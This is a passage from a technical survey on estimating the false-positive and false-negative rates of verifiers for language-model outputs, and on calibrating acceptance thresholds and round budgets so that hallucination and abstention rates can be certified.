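To measure how large this effect can be, Iyengar computed the false-positive rate of HumanEval's original tests for 17 models, taking the longer HumanEval+ suite as ground truth. The rate ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between false-positive rate and model accuracy was 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, another set of programming problems. An operator who estimated ε_fp from Vicuna-7B's errors on HumanEval and then deployed GPT-4o would underestimate it by a factor of about 20.

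Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they reported more false positives from weaker models. They measured the error among answers, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar measured ε_fp, which rises. Both can happen at once. For example, suppose the tests accept every correct program, a weak model has ρ = 0.1 and ε_fp = 1.5%, and a strong one has ρ = 0.9 and ε_fp = 31% (the values of ρ are invented). The error among answers is 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. But H after one round rises from 1.4% to 3.1%, because the strong model's wrong programs, though fewer, pass the tests much more often.

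This is probably because a weak model's programs fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail on rare inputs that a short test suite omits. When Stroebl and colleagues read ten false positives, they found a function that handled integers but failed on decimals, another that failed on an empty list, and a third that was too slow on large inputs.

Verifiers that give a score can behave differently from those that only pass or fail an answer. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models (networks trained to score answers). At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the count dropped to 9, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. Resetting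 the threshold removes that shift, but has statistical conditions of its own. A pass/fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the operator can only measure its error rates again whenever the generator changes.

### Faulty reference labels

Every count so far assumes that the ground truth is correct. If the reference wrongly rejects a valid candidate and the verifier accepts it, the candidate is counted as a false positive. This distorts the measured false-positive rate most for strong generators, because they produce few truly wrong candidates and the mislabeled ones make up a larger share of those the reference rejects.

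Suppose the verifier accepts all valid candidates and 1% of wrong ones, and the reference mislabels 2% of the valid ones as wrong. Out of 1,000 candidates with ρ = 0.9, the reference labels 118 as wrong, of which 100 are wrong and 18 are valid. The verifier accepts the 18 valid ones and one of the wrong ones, so the measured ε_fp is 19/118, or 16%. With ρ = 0.1 it would be 1.2%. Faulty labels can therefore make the measured ε_fp rise with generator strength even if the verifier accepts the same fraction of every generator's wrong candidates.

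Stroebl and colleagues found such faults in MBPP+, the extended version of MBPP. On 28 tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the longer suite, whichever model had written it, mainly because of a bug in how the suite compared large numbers. The team removed these tasks, and the benchmark's maintainers had already withdrawn 21 others. Iyengar lists 399 MBPP tasks, the number before any of these removals, so label faults may account for part of the rise he found on that benchmark.

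*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues' paper on repeated sampling, warns that software tests can both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. A well-known recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real bug and the project's tests check the fix. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

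That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if every unexamined task is sound. This share of tasks does not directly measure ε_fn, the share of correct solutions that the tests reject. Using such tests as the verifier raises ε_fn and makes the system abstain more. If an operator instead uses them as ground truth for another verifier, such as a language model that reviews patches, they inflate that verifier's measured ε_fp.

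Human labels can be biased if annotators see the verifier's verdict before deciding. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products and films missing from the catalogue, the labelling form displayed the automatic judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this biases the labels towards the judge, which makes both of its error rates look too low. Hiding the verdict until the annotator has decided avoids this.

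### Pooling tasks of unequal difficulty

An error rate pooled over candidates from many tasks is a weighted average of the per-task rates. The false-positive rate ε_fp weights each task by its number of wrong candidates, so hard tasks dominate it. Easy tasks dominate the false-negative rate ε_fn because they supply most of the valid candidates.

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of easy tasks (ρ = 0.9) and hard tasks (ρ = 0.01), and the verifier accepts 95% of valid candidates on the easy tasks but only 50% on the hard ones. The pooled ε_fn is 5.5%, because about 99% of the valid candidates come from easy tasks. But the system spends most of its later rounds on hard tasks, where ε_fn is 50%. An abstention bound that uses the pooled rate for those tasks would be too low.

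The pooled ε_fp can differ from the average of the per-task rates. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and ε_fp is 10% on those and 1% on the hard ones. The average over tasks is 5.5%, but the rate over pooled wrong candidates could be 1.8% because hard tasks produce most of the wrong candidates. The bound H ≤ q·w uses the pooled rate, multiplied by the overall share of wrong candidates. For a user who brings only easy tasks, the relevant ε_fp is 10%.

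Iyengar found that the accuracy of language-model judges varies with difficulty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across tasks, difficulty had a correlation of 0.54 with the true-acceptance rate and 0.65 with the false-positive rate. Forecasts that pooled these rates across tasks predicted that extra judge calls would help about twice as much as they did. Using each task's own rates removed nearly all of the error.

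### Correcting for an imperfect judge

When experts are expensive, a language model can label thousands of candidates while experts label only a few hundred. The raw share that the model marks correct is biased, but Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction in 1978.

Let t be the probability that the judge marks a correct answer as correct, and f the probability that it marks a wrong one as correct. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge marks a share p = tθ + f(1 − θ) as correct. This is the acceptance formula s = cρ + ε_fp(1 − ρ) in other letters. Solving for θ gives

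θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (f = 0.3). If that judge marks 480 of 1,000 answers correct, the raw share is 48%, but the corrected share is (0.48 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 30%. For this judge, the raw share is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

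Since t and f are estimates too, their uncertainty has to go into the interval. With N answers judged, and expert labels on m₁ correct and m₀ wrong ones, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²·t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

With 100 expert labels of each kind, the standard error in the example is 6 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 18% to 42%. A small-sample adjustment that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend changes the interval to 17% to 41%. Three quarters of the variance comes from the 100 wrong answers used to estimate f, so labelling more wrong answers would narrow the interval, but judging another 10,000 answers would hardly change it. Their method starts with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then allocates the remaining labels where they shorten the interval most.

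The correction divides by t − f, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when this difference is small, that is, when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

Rare errors are harder to measure, and certificates are mostly about rare errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. In calibration, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a judge with the same error rates checked a sample in which 0.5% of answers were wrong, it would flag 3.6% of the answers, and most of those flags would be false alarms. The correction subtracts the false-alarm rate, but 3 out of 94 is compatible with any rate from 0.7% to 9%, so the corrected estimate could not distinguish 0.5% from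 zero.

The corrected rate can be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the experts had labelled only three items missing from the film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero. No formula can recover a rate from a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that monitors transaction agents in production, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

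The correction also assumes that t and f are the same for the judged answers as for the calibration set. The share of correct answers can differ between the two, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues consider an advantage over methods that require both samples to come from the same distribution. But reusing one calibration for several generators assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them, and Iyengar's results for test suites and reward models suggest that it often does not.

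Measuring ε_fp with a judge depends on how well the judge grades the wrong answers that the verifier accepted. If the verifier is a language model, the judge may be especially likely to mark these answers correct too. A value of f measured on all wrong answers would then be too low for the accepted ones. Experts should therefore calibrate the judge separately on accepted and rejected candidates.

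### Training a detector on correct answers alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealised setting, training a verifier only on correct statements fails for most collections of possible truths. Such training would be convenient because correct statements are plentiful, for instance in textbooks and encyclopaedias, while labelled errors are scarce.

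The formal model has a list of possible worlds, each of which fixes the set of true statements. The detector is not told which world is actual. It receives true statements one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether the generator can output a particular statement and whether that statement is true in a particular world on the list. After each example, it guesses whether the generator ever outputs something false. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

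To see the difficulty, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world they are all true, and in each of the others only the first n are true, for some n. The generator can output all of them. We start by showing the detector statements 1 to 5 over and over. If only those five are true, the generator hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually guess that it does. We then add statement 6 and repeat the first six until the detector makes the same guess again, then add statement 7, and so on. Continuing forever shows the detector every statement, so they are all true and the generator never hallucinates, but the detector has wrongly guessed infinitely often that it does.

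Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations is possible exactly when the detector could identify the actual world from true statements alone. Angluin showed in 1980 that few collections of possible worlds allow this.

Hallucination can be detected if the examples cover all statements, each marked true or false. The detector checks whether the generator can output any statement marked false, and it will eventually find one if and only if the generator hallucinates. This works for every countable collection of worlds.

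The theorem concerns whether a generator ever errs, so one false output counts as much as a million, whereas a certificate allows a small ε_fp. It also does not apply to proof checkers or simulators, which follow fixed rules rather than learning from examples. It is still a good reason to include labelled errors when training a verifier, though Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many a detector needs.

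## Setting the verifier's acceptance threshold

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict. A reward model outputs a number, a language-model judge can estimate the probability that an answer is right, and a test suite can report the fraction of tests passed. The operator chooses a threshold λ, and the verifier accepts a candidate if its score is at least λ and rejects it otherwise, so ε_fp and ε_fn both depend on λ.

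The table lists ten labelled candidates in order of score. Each row gives the rates when λ equals that row's score, so the verifier accepts that candidate and every one above it. H and A are for a single round.

| Score | Label | ε_fp | ε_fn | H | A | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | valid | 0% | 83% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 25% | 83% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.91 | valid | 25% | 67% | 10% | 70% | 33% |
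| 0.88 | valid | 25% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 0.80 | valid | 25% | 33% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.74 | valid | 25% | 17% | 10% | 40% | 17% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 50% | 17% | 20% | 30% | 29% |
| 0.52 | valid | 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 75% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

As λ falls, ε_fp and H never decrease, and ε_fn and A never increase. The error among answers, however, jumps from 0% to 50%, drops to 17% and then climbs unevenly to 40%. Lowering λ from 0.95 to 0.74 leaves H unchanged, halves abstention and cuts the error among answers by two thirds.

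With more rounds, H stops being monotone too. For a task whose candidates are distributed like the ten in the table, with twenty independent rounds allowed, H is 49% at λ = 0.95 but 17% at λ = 0.74. The stricter verifier rejects most of the valid candidates, and half of the candidates it accepts are wrong.

Ten candidates are too few to choose λ from. The row with the lowest error among answers, λ = 0.98, has only one accepted candidate. The methods below choose λ from a calibration set so that a limit α on some rate also holds for future candidates. They differ mainly in which rate they limit. All assume that the calibration candidates are independent, one per task, and come from the same generator and task population as in deployment.

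### Limiting the false-positive rate

A Neyman–Pearson threshold fixes a limit on one type of error and then makes the other as small as it can. Nie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *FACTTEST*, apply this idea to language models that answer questions, with the limit on ε_fp:

1. Take the n₀ wrong answers in the calibration set and ignore the valid ones.
2. Find the largest m for which a binomial variable with n₀ trials and success probability α has probability at most δ of being m or less.
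3. Set λ so that only the m highest-scoring wrong answers pass.
4. If even m = 0 does not qualify, reject everything.

With α = 5%, δ = 10% and 100 wrong answers, m is 1, so the verifier may accept only 1% of the wrong answers in the sample. With 1,000 wrong answers, m is 40, or 4%. With fewer than 45 wrong answers, the rule rejects everything. For the 0.5% limit at δ = 5%, the rule needs 598 wrong answers, the same number as in the earlier ten-round example.

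The method needs no correction for searching over every possible threshold. Let t be the score that exactly a fraction α of all wrong answers exceed. Because ε_fp is monotone, the rule fails only if it sets λ below t. This can happen only if at most m of the n₀ wrong answers score above t, and step 2 keeps the probability of that at or below δ.

The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one, because it covers only ε_fp. Nie and colleagues scored each question by asking the model several times and measuring how much its answers varied. With α = 5%, the accuracy of OpenLLaMA-3B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, rose from 37% on all questions to 78% on those it answered, so 22% of its answers were still wrong. If ε_fp was within its limit, the model gave wrong answers to at most 3.2% of all questions, and therefore answered no more than about 15% of them.

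On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, one version of the method slightly lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy, from 36% on all questions to 33% on those it answered. By the same arithmetic, it answered fewer than 5% of the questions. A 5% bound on ε_fp is therefore compatible with a 67% error rate among the questions answered.

In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) use similar statistics to limit the opposite error. They calibrate on questions that the model answers correctly and limit the share of these that the detector flags, here ε_fn. Their guarantee would help to bound abstention because it implies a minimum for c, but it doesn't limit the share of wrong answers that the detector lets through. Both papers' guarantees limit a "false" rate at level α, so a reader has to check whether the calibration scores came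 from right or wrong answers.

### Limiting wrong acceptances with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, works for any bounded loss that never increases as λ rises. One such loss is 1 if the verifier accepts a wrong candidate and 0 otherwise. Its average is w, the probability that a fresh candidate is both wrong and accepted. For this loss, the method chooses the lowest λ at which

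(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration candidates, valid and wrong together, and k is the number that are wrong and accepted. In the ten-candidate table with α = 20%, k can be at most 1, which gives λ = 0.74.

The "+1" counts the next candidate as wrong and accepted, which is the worst case. Suppose the operator could include that candidate in the sample and choose the lowest λ at which at most a fraction α of all n + 1 candidates are wrong and accepted. By symmetry, the new candidate is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that it is wrong and accepted is at most α. The real rule always counts the new candidate as wrong and accepted, so its λ is never lower than this one. Raising λ can't turn a rejection into an acceptance, so the bound still holds. This last step fails for a loss that can rise with λ.

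The guarantee is weaker than a bound with confidence 1 − δ because it keeps w at or below α only on average over calibration sets. An unlucky set can produce a threshold with a much higher w. However, the method needs fewer labels. For α = 0.5%, 199 labeled candidates are enough if none is both wrong and accepted, whereas a bound at 95% confidence needs 598. If candidates are independent given the task, H ≤ q·w, so H after ten rounds is at most 5% on average over calibration sets.

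### Limiting the error among answers

Someone who has just received an answer wants a limit on the error among answers. Conformal risk control does not directly provide one because this rate is not monotone, although other forms of risk control drop that condition. The usual approach is to test a short list of thresholds and correct for their number. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, uses the following rule:

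1. Choose G thresholds to test, for example those that accept the top 10, 20 or 30 calibration candidates.
2. At each one, count the accepted candidates and the wrong ones among them.
3. Compute an exact binomial upper bound on the error among answers at confidence 1 − δ/G.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, issue no certificate and accept nothing.

Each of the G bounds has at most a δ/G chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. The operator can therefore pick whichever passing threshold accepts the most outputs. Without dividing δ by G, testing twenty thresholds at δ = 10% could raise the chance that at least one bound is too low well above 10%.

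Each of the three rates can be small while another is very large. In a single round, w equals (1 − ρ)·ε_fp and also equals the acceptance rate times the error among answers. A limit on ε_fp or on the error among answers therefore limits w, but a limit on w does not limit either of the other two. If a verifier accepts one candidate in a thousand and all of those are wrong, w is 0.1% and the error among answers is 100%. If a generator is right 99.9% of the time and its verifier accepts everything, the error among answers is 0.1% and ε_fp is 100%. Limiting any of these rates does not limit how often the system abstains.

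### Selective generation for text and code

Lee and colleagues use a single-attempt scheme called selective generation for free text. They set its threshold with the same kind of binomial bound, and their simplest score is the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

Labels are the main expense, because people have to judge whether each answer entails the reference. Lee and colleagues therefore train a classifier on a small labelled set and let it label the rest. Among the released answers,

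true error = error according to the classifier + wrong answers it marks as right − right answers it marks as wrong

with each term expressed as a share of those answers. The method bounds each of the three terms and combines the results into an upper bound on the true error. If no threshold meets the requested limit, it returns the one with the smallest bound it can prove. An operator who asks for 5% may get a certificate for 12%, and has to read the bound that comes back.

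*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) replaces the classifier with automatically generated tests. A fuzzer generates varied inputs and runs the reference solution on them to obtain the expected outputs. The method then uses binary search to choose a threshold, which tests about log₂ n thresholds for n calibration tasks, and divides δ by that number.

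By default, a program counts as correct if it would pass at least 65% of the generated tests. This is looser than the usual standard of passing every test, but the difference was small in practice. On the APPS programming problems, 22.4% of GPT-4o's released programs were wrong by the 65% standard and 22.7% by the usual one, apparently because most programs either work or fail badly. However, the guarantee covers only the 65% standard.

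A finite set of tests can mark a wrong program as right, so the method adds 5 percentage points to the bound to allow for this error. It subtracts nothing for right programs that the tests mark as wrong, and this omission can only loosen the bound. The method adds tests until the program reaches 65%, up to a maximum of 150 tests. If it then uses the same tests to decide whether the program is correct, 5 points may be too few, because repeated checking gives a wrong program more chances to pass.

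The results for GPT-4o at δ = 10% were:

| Problems | Limit | Error when answering everything | Error among answers | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

APPS was the only benchmark where the method had to remove errors to meet the limit. GPT-4o was already within the limit on MBPP and Mercury, so the method released almost everything on those two.

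On HumanEval, the model's error rate was also within the 30% limit, yet the method withheld five out of six answers, probably because the dataset is small. HumanEval has 164 problems, and at most 131 were available for calibration. An observed error rate of 20.7% on 131 problems gives an upper bound of about 35% after adding the 5 percentage points, so the method could not certify that answering every problem would keep the error rate within 30%.

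A score that includes results from running the program works better than the model's confidence alone. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Jeong and colleagues averaged the model's confidence with the fraction of held-out tests the program passed. With a 25% limit on error, the error on MBPP fell from 49.1% to 14.5%, and the model answered 57.6% of the problems.

### The certification floor

Balaji works out the smallest sample that can certify anything. The best possible evidence at a given threshold is a accepted calibration candidates with no errors among them. By the earlier calculation for zero errors, with δ/G in place of δ, this certifies α only if

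a ≥ ⌈log(G/δ) / −log(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For δ = 10%, the floor is:

| Limit α | 20 thresholds | 1 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 104 | 45 |
| 10% | 51 | 22 |

Only accepted candidates count toward the required sample, so the calibration set has to be larger. A single error among them raises the requirement further. If 5% of accepted candidates are wrong, certifying a limit of 10% with 20 thresholds takes about 195 accepted candidates.

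Balaji tested the rule on seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters solving GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The calibration sets had 67 to 158 problems each, about as many as an expert might label by hand. Each candidate was a reasoning trace, the model's written working and final answer, and counted as wrong if its final answer was wrong. Classifiers trained on different signals scored the traces. One used the probabilities of the generated tokens, and another, called a probe, used the model's internal activations.

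At a limit of 5%, the average share of traces accepted was below 0.1% for every signal. The floor of 104 was larger than the calibration set for four of the seven models. Even an accurate model could fail to meet a looser limit. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 8.9% of problems, which meant about seven wrong answers among its 74 calibration problems. Certifying even an 8.9% limit required the verifier to rank all of those wrong answers below the top 58.

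A tighter statistical bound would not have helped much. Two alternatives to the exact binomial bound never accepted more traces, and in theory no other non-randomised test on the same counts is more powerful. The correction for 20 thresholds was a bigger limitation because it more than doubles the floor.

Conformal selection, a related method, is limited instead by the number of wrong candidates in the calibration set. It compares each new score with the scores of those candidates and limits the average share of wrong answers among those it accepts. With 25 wrong candidates and a limit of 10%, it must accept either at least 38.5% of a batch or nothing. A better generator usually raises this minimum, because it produces fewer wrong candidates and operators tend to want a stricter limit. With the limit set at each model's own error rate, the method accepted nothing in 74% of trials.

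### Certificates that are rarely issued

A procedure is valid if the chance that it issues a false certificate is at most δ, so issuing no certificate counts as a success. If the procedure issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is false can be as high as δ/P, or 100% when P is δ or less. For example, a procedure could ignore the data, certify everything at random 10% of the time, and otherwise certify nothing. It would be valid at δ = 10% even if every certificate it issued were false.

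Real procedures can behave similarly, as Balaji showed in a simulation where the true error rates were known. The generator was wrong 16% of the time, the limit was 8%, and there were 154 calibration problems. The AUC, the chance that a valid trace outscored a wrong one, was 71%. The standard rule issued a certificate in only 0.5% of 20,000 trials, and 52% of those certificates were false. False certificates therefore occurred in 0.26% of all trials, far below the permitted 10%. In another setting, 69% of the issued certificates were false.

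When a certificate was false, the true error was not far above the limit. In the example, half of the false certificates had a true error no more than 12% above the 8% limit, or at most about 9%. But the high rate of false certificates matters to an operator who fails to get a certificate and keeps labeling new samples until they get one. In the same example, the certificate they eventually get is false 52% of the time.

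The problem lessens when the verifier is good enough that the rule often issues certificates. With an AUC of 82% and a limit of 12%, the rule issued a certificate in 56% of trials and accepted 32% of traces on average. Only 0.3% of these certificates were false. Balaji recommends reporting the probability of issuing a certificate alongside the share of answers accepted, because that share is an average over trials and can hide that most trials accept nothing.

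### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test, also by Angelopoulos and colleagues, treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. It applies to the error among answers because it does not need the rate to be monotone. One version avoids dividing δ by the number of thresholds:

1. Fix the thresholds and their order without looking at the calibration data.
2. For the first threshold, assume that its error among answers exceeds α. Compute the probability of seeing as few errors as the calibration set shows if the rate were exactly α.
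3. If this probability is at most δ, certify the threshold and test the next one in the same way. Otherwise stop.
4. Use the last threshold certified, or none if the first test failed.

The procedure certifies a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Later mistakes don't add to this risk because the procedure can make them only after making the first.

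The order in which thresholds are tested matters a great deal. If the procedure starts with the strictest threshold, it stops at once, because that threshold accepts too few calibration candidates to reach the certification floor. Starting with the first threshold that passes would break the guarantee, because the starting point would then depend on the calibration data. Balaji's version sets the thresholds from the data used to train the scorer and starts at a fixed multiple of the floor, between 1 and 4, chosen by simulation before anyone looks at the calibration labels.

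For the 12% limit in the simulation above, the floor for one threshold is 19 candidates and the chosen multiple is 4, so the procedure starts with the threshold that accepts about half of the 154 candidates. It issued a certificate in 85% of trials and accepted 64% of traces on average, twice as many as the standard rule. But it issued a false certificate in 5.3% of trials, compared with 0.1% for the standard rule. Both rates are within the permitted 10%.

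On the real data, the averages over seven models and three signals were:

| Limit, relative to the model's own error rate | Standard rule: certificate issued | Standard rule: traces accepted | Balaji's version: certificate issued | Balaji's version: traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 21% | 50% | 39% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 5% | 28% | 16% |
| Half | 1% | 0.4% | 7% | 3% |

Even the better procedure usually certified nothing when the required error rate was meaningfully below the model's own. More labeled problems help if the verifier is fairly good. In simulations with a 12% error limit and a verifier AUC of 76%, about 200 labeled problems were enough to obtain a certificate in most trials, and about 500 were enough to accept half the traces. With an AUC of 66%, even 3,000 were not enough to accept half.

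A better score can save a lot of labelling. With the error limit set at three quarters of the model's own error rate, the standard rule accepted about three times as many traces using the probe as using token probabilities.

### Agreement among programs as a score

When a model writes many programs for the same task, the share that behave identically can serve as a score. In the MIT master's thesis *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri (2025) drew 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku for each task and ran them all on inputs written by GPT-4o. Programs with the same outputs on every input formed a cluster, so the system did not need to know the correct outputs. It returned a program from the largest cluster if that cluster's share of the 100 programs reached a threshold, and abstained otherwise.

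On 212 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems, a single random program was wrong about 65% of the time. Ravuri reports that with one threshold, the system answered 36.8% of tasks and 2% of those answers were wrong. With a stricter threshold of 57% agreement, it answered 15.6% of tasks and made no errors.

The 2% is probably a share of all tasks, which would make it H rather than the error rate among answers. The thesis also reports 54 tasks solved at a threshold for 1% error, compared with 33 at the threshold with no errors. If the 1% were a share of returned answers, that threshold could not have allowed even one error, since one wrong answer in 55 is 1.8%. If the 2% is a share of all tasks, it allows four wrong answers beside 78 correct ones, so the error rate among answers could be as high as 4.9%, which would still be a large improvement on 65%.

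Neither figure is a certificate, because Ravuri chose the thresholds on the same tasks used to report the results. The zero-error result rests on 33 answers, which at δ = 10% would certify an error rate of at most 6.7% if the threshold had been fixed in advance, or 15% if it had been chosen from 20 candidates. Ravuri also removed seven tasks that have several correct outputs, and the system had got all seven tasks wrong. With those tasks included, the system solves 31.1% and 15.1% of tasks at the two thresholds.

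The thesis proves an exponential bound on sampling noise. A cluster is very unlikely to look much larger among 100 programs than it is in the model's full distribution, but the largest cluster may still be wrong. If a model misreads a task the same way most of the time, the wrong programs agree, and drawing more of them won't reveal the mistake. On HumanEval, where the system solved 85.2% of tasks, four wrong programs passed the threshold, and Ravuri traced all four to misread instructions. When each of these tasks included a clarifying sentence, the model solved all four with high agreement.

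### Using a calibrated threshold in a loop

All these methods calibrate on one candidate per task, but a generator–verifier loop may try many. Limits on ε_fp and w can still be used if candidates are independent given the task, since H ≤ q·w. A limit on the error among answers does not carry over to multiple rounds. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, that error rose from 11% after one round to 18% after ten with the same verifier, because more of the later answers come from hard tasks.

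Balaji measured a similar effect with best-of-n selection, in which the system draws n traces and keeps the highest-scoring one. At a given threshold, this system answers the same tasks as a loop with a budget of n, though it may return a different candidate. For Qwen3-4B with the probe and a limit of 10%, the error among answers rose from about 9% for a single trace to 15% for the best of 32. Calibration on single traces produced a threshold in only 5% of trials, so the system usually answered nothing.

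The error rate among accepted traces also exceeded the limit when Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on GSM8K to six other sets of questions. This happened in 40 of the 45 cases where the model's own error rate on the new questions was above the limit, and in none of the 27 cases where it was below.

Calibrating on the output of the whole system restores the guarantee for repeated attempts. Balaji did this for best-of-n by labelling the selected traces instead of random ones. The certificates were valid again, but with n = 32 the share of traces accepted fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four main combinations of model and signal. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, the share rose from 9% to 22%. Choosing the best of 32 had lowered that model's error to 12%, below its limit of 16%.

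The same approach works for a loop that stops at the first acceptance. The operator runs the complete loop on each calibration task, labels the answer it returns, and applies Learn-then-Test to those labels. The rounds within a run may depend on each other because each task contributes one independent run. Each combination of threshold and budget is a separate hypothesis, so the operator has to choose the testing order before looking at the data.

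## Choosing how many rounds to allow

Extra rounds lower the abstention rate but can raise the hallucination rate. An operator who has set a limit on each therefore needs a budget that is neither too small nor too large. For a generator whose distribution stays fixed, Soh and Lim derive both ends of the permitted range from their lemma:

1. The system abstains with probability at most (1 − cρ)^q. Requiring this to be at most β and taking logarithms gives q ≥ log β / log(1 − cρ). The inequality changes direction because log(1 − cρ) is negative.
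2. The system returns a wrong answer with probability at most q·ε_fp(1 − ρ). Requiring this to be at most α gives q ≤ α / (ε_fp(1 − ρ)).

The permitted range is therefore

log β / log(1 − cρ) ≤ q ≤ α / (ε_fp(1 − ρ))

For the easy task from before (ρ = 0.3, c = 0.9, ε_fp = 0.02) with both limits set to 5%, the lower end of the range is 9.5 and the upper end is 3.6. The system needs at least 10 rounds but may have at most 3, so the range is empty. Yet the exact rates for independent candidates at q = 10 are H = 4.8% and A = 3.5%, which meet both limits.

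### Counting only the rounds that take place

The upper end is too strict because it counts all q rounds for every run, and most runs on this task end early. The earlier bound that levels off as q grows counts only the rounds that take place. When ten rounds are allowed, runs on this task average at most 1 + 0.73 + … + 0.73^9 = 3.54 rounds. Each round adds at most ε_fp(1 − ρ) = 1.4% to H, so H is at most 3.54 × 1.4% = 4.96%.

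The table compares this summed bound with the simple bound and the exact rates.

| q | H, simple bound | H, summed bound | H, exact | A, bound | A, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.20% | 3.17% | 3.12% | 38.9% | 36.7% |
| 9 | 12.60% | 4.88% | 4.69% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 14.00% | 4.96% | 4.76% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 11 | 15.40% | 5.02% | 4.80% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

Under the summed bound, only a budget of q = 10 rounds passes. Under the exact rates, every budget of nine or more rounds passes, because H never exceeds 4.93% on this task. The exact rates require independent candidates and exact values of ρ, c and ε_fp. The summed bound requires only lower bounds on ρ and c and an upper bound on ε_fp, which an operator can get from a calibration set.

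Summing also allows a less accurate verifier. At ten rounds, the simple bound certifies H ≤ 5% only if ε_fp is at most 0.71%, while the summed bound allows up to 2.01%. By the label counts given earlier, an operator using the summed bound has to label almost two thirds fewer wrong candidates.

An empty range does not prove that a system is unreliable, because both ends come from upper bounds on the failure rates. Proving that no budget works requires a lower bound. For independent candidates, H equals the error rate among answers times 1 − A, so any budget that keeps A at or below β gives an H of at least (1 − β) times that error rate. On the hard task (ρ = 0.01), the error rate among answers is 69%, so H is at least 65% whenever A is at most 5%. The range for this task is empty, with a lower end of 332 rounds and an upper end of 2, and the lower bound on H confirms that no budget is acceptable.

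### An example from research mathematics

In Google DeepMind's work on open mathematical problems, valid answers are scarce and the verifier is a language model. Its agent Aletheia generates, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on 700 conjectures by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open.

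The verifier passed 212 of the agent's answers, and human experts reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 meaningfully correct. The other 50 were mathematically sound but did not count as real answers to the problem.

The abstention rate was therefore 70%. The error among the graded answers was 69% if technical correctness is enough and 94% if answers must also be meaningful. The system gave a valid answer to at most 25 of the 700 problems (3.6%), counting all 12 undecided answers as meaningful. Experts evaluated only the answers that passed the verifier, so a verifier that rejected many good proofs could explain part of this low figure, though for open problems a low valid mass is the more likely cause.

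More rounds would not have fixed the error rate. The verifier accepted about 14 answers that were not meaningful for each one that was. To bring the error among answers down to 5% while keeping the same 13 meaningful answers, it would have had to accept about 270 times fewer wrong ones. Instead, experts filtered out the wrong answers, grading about 15 answers for each meaningful one they found.

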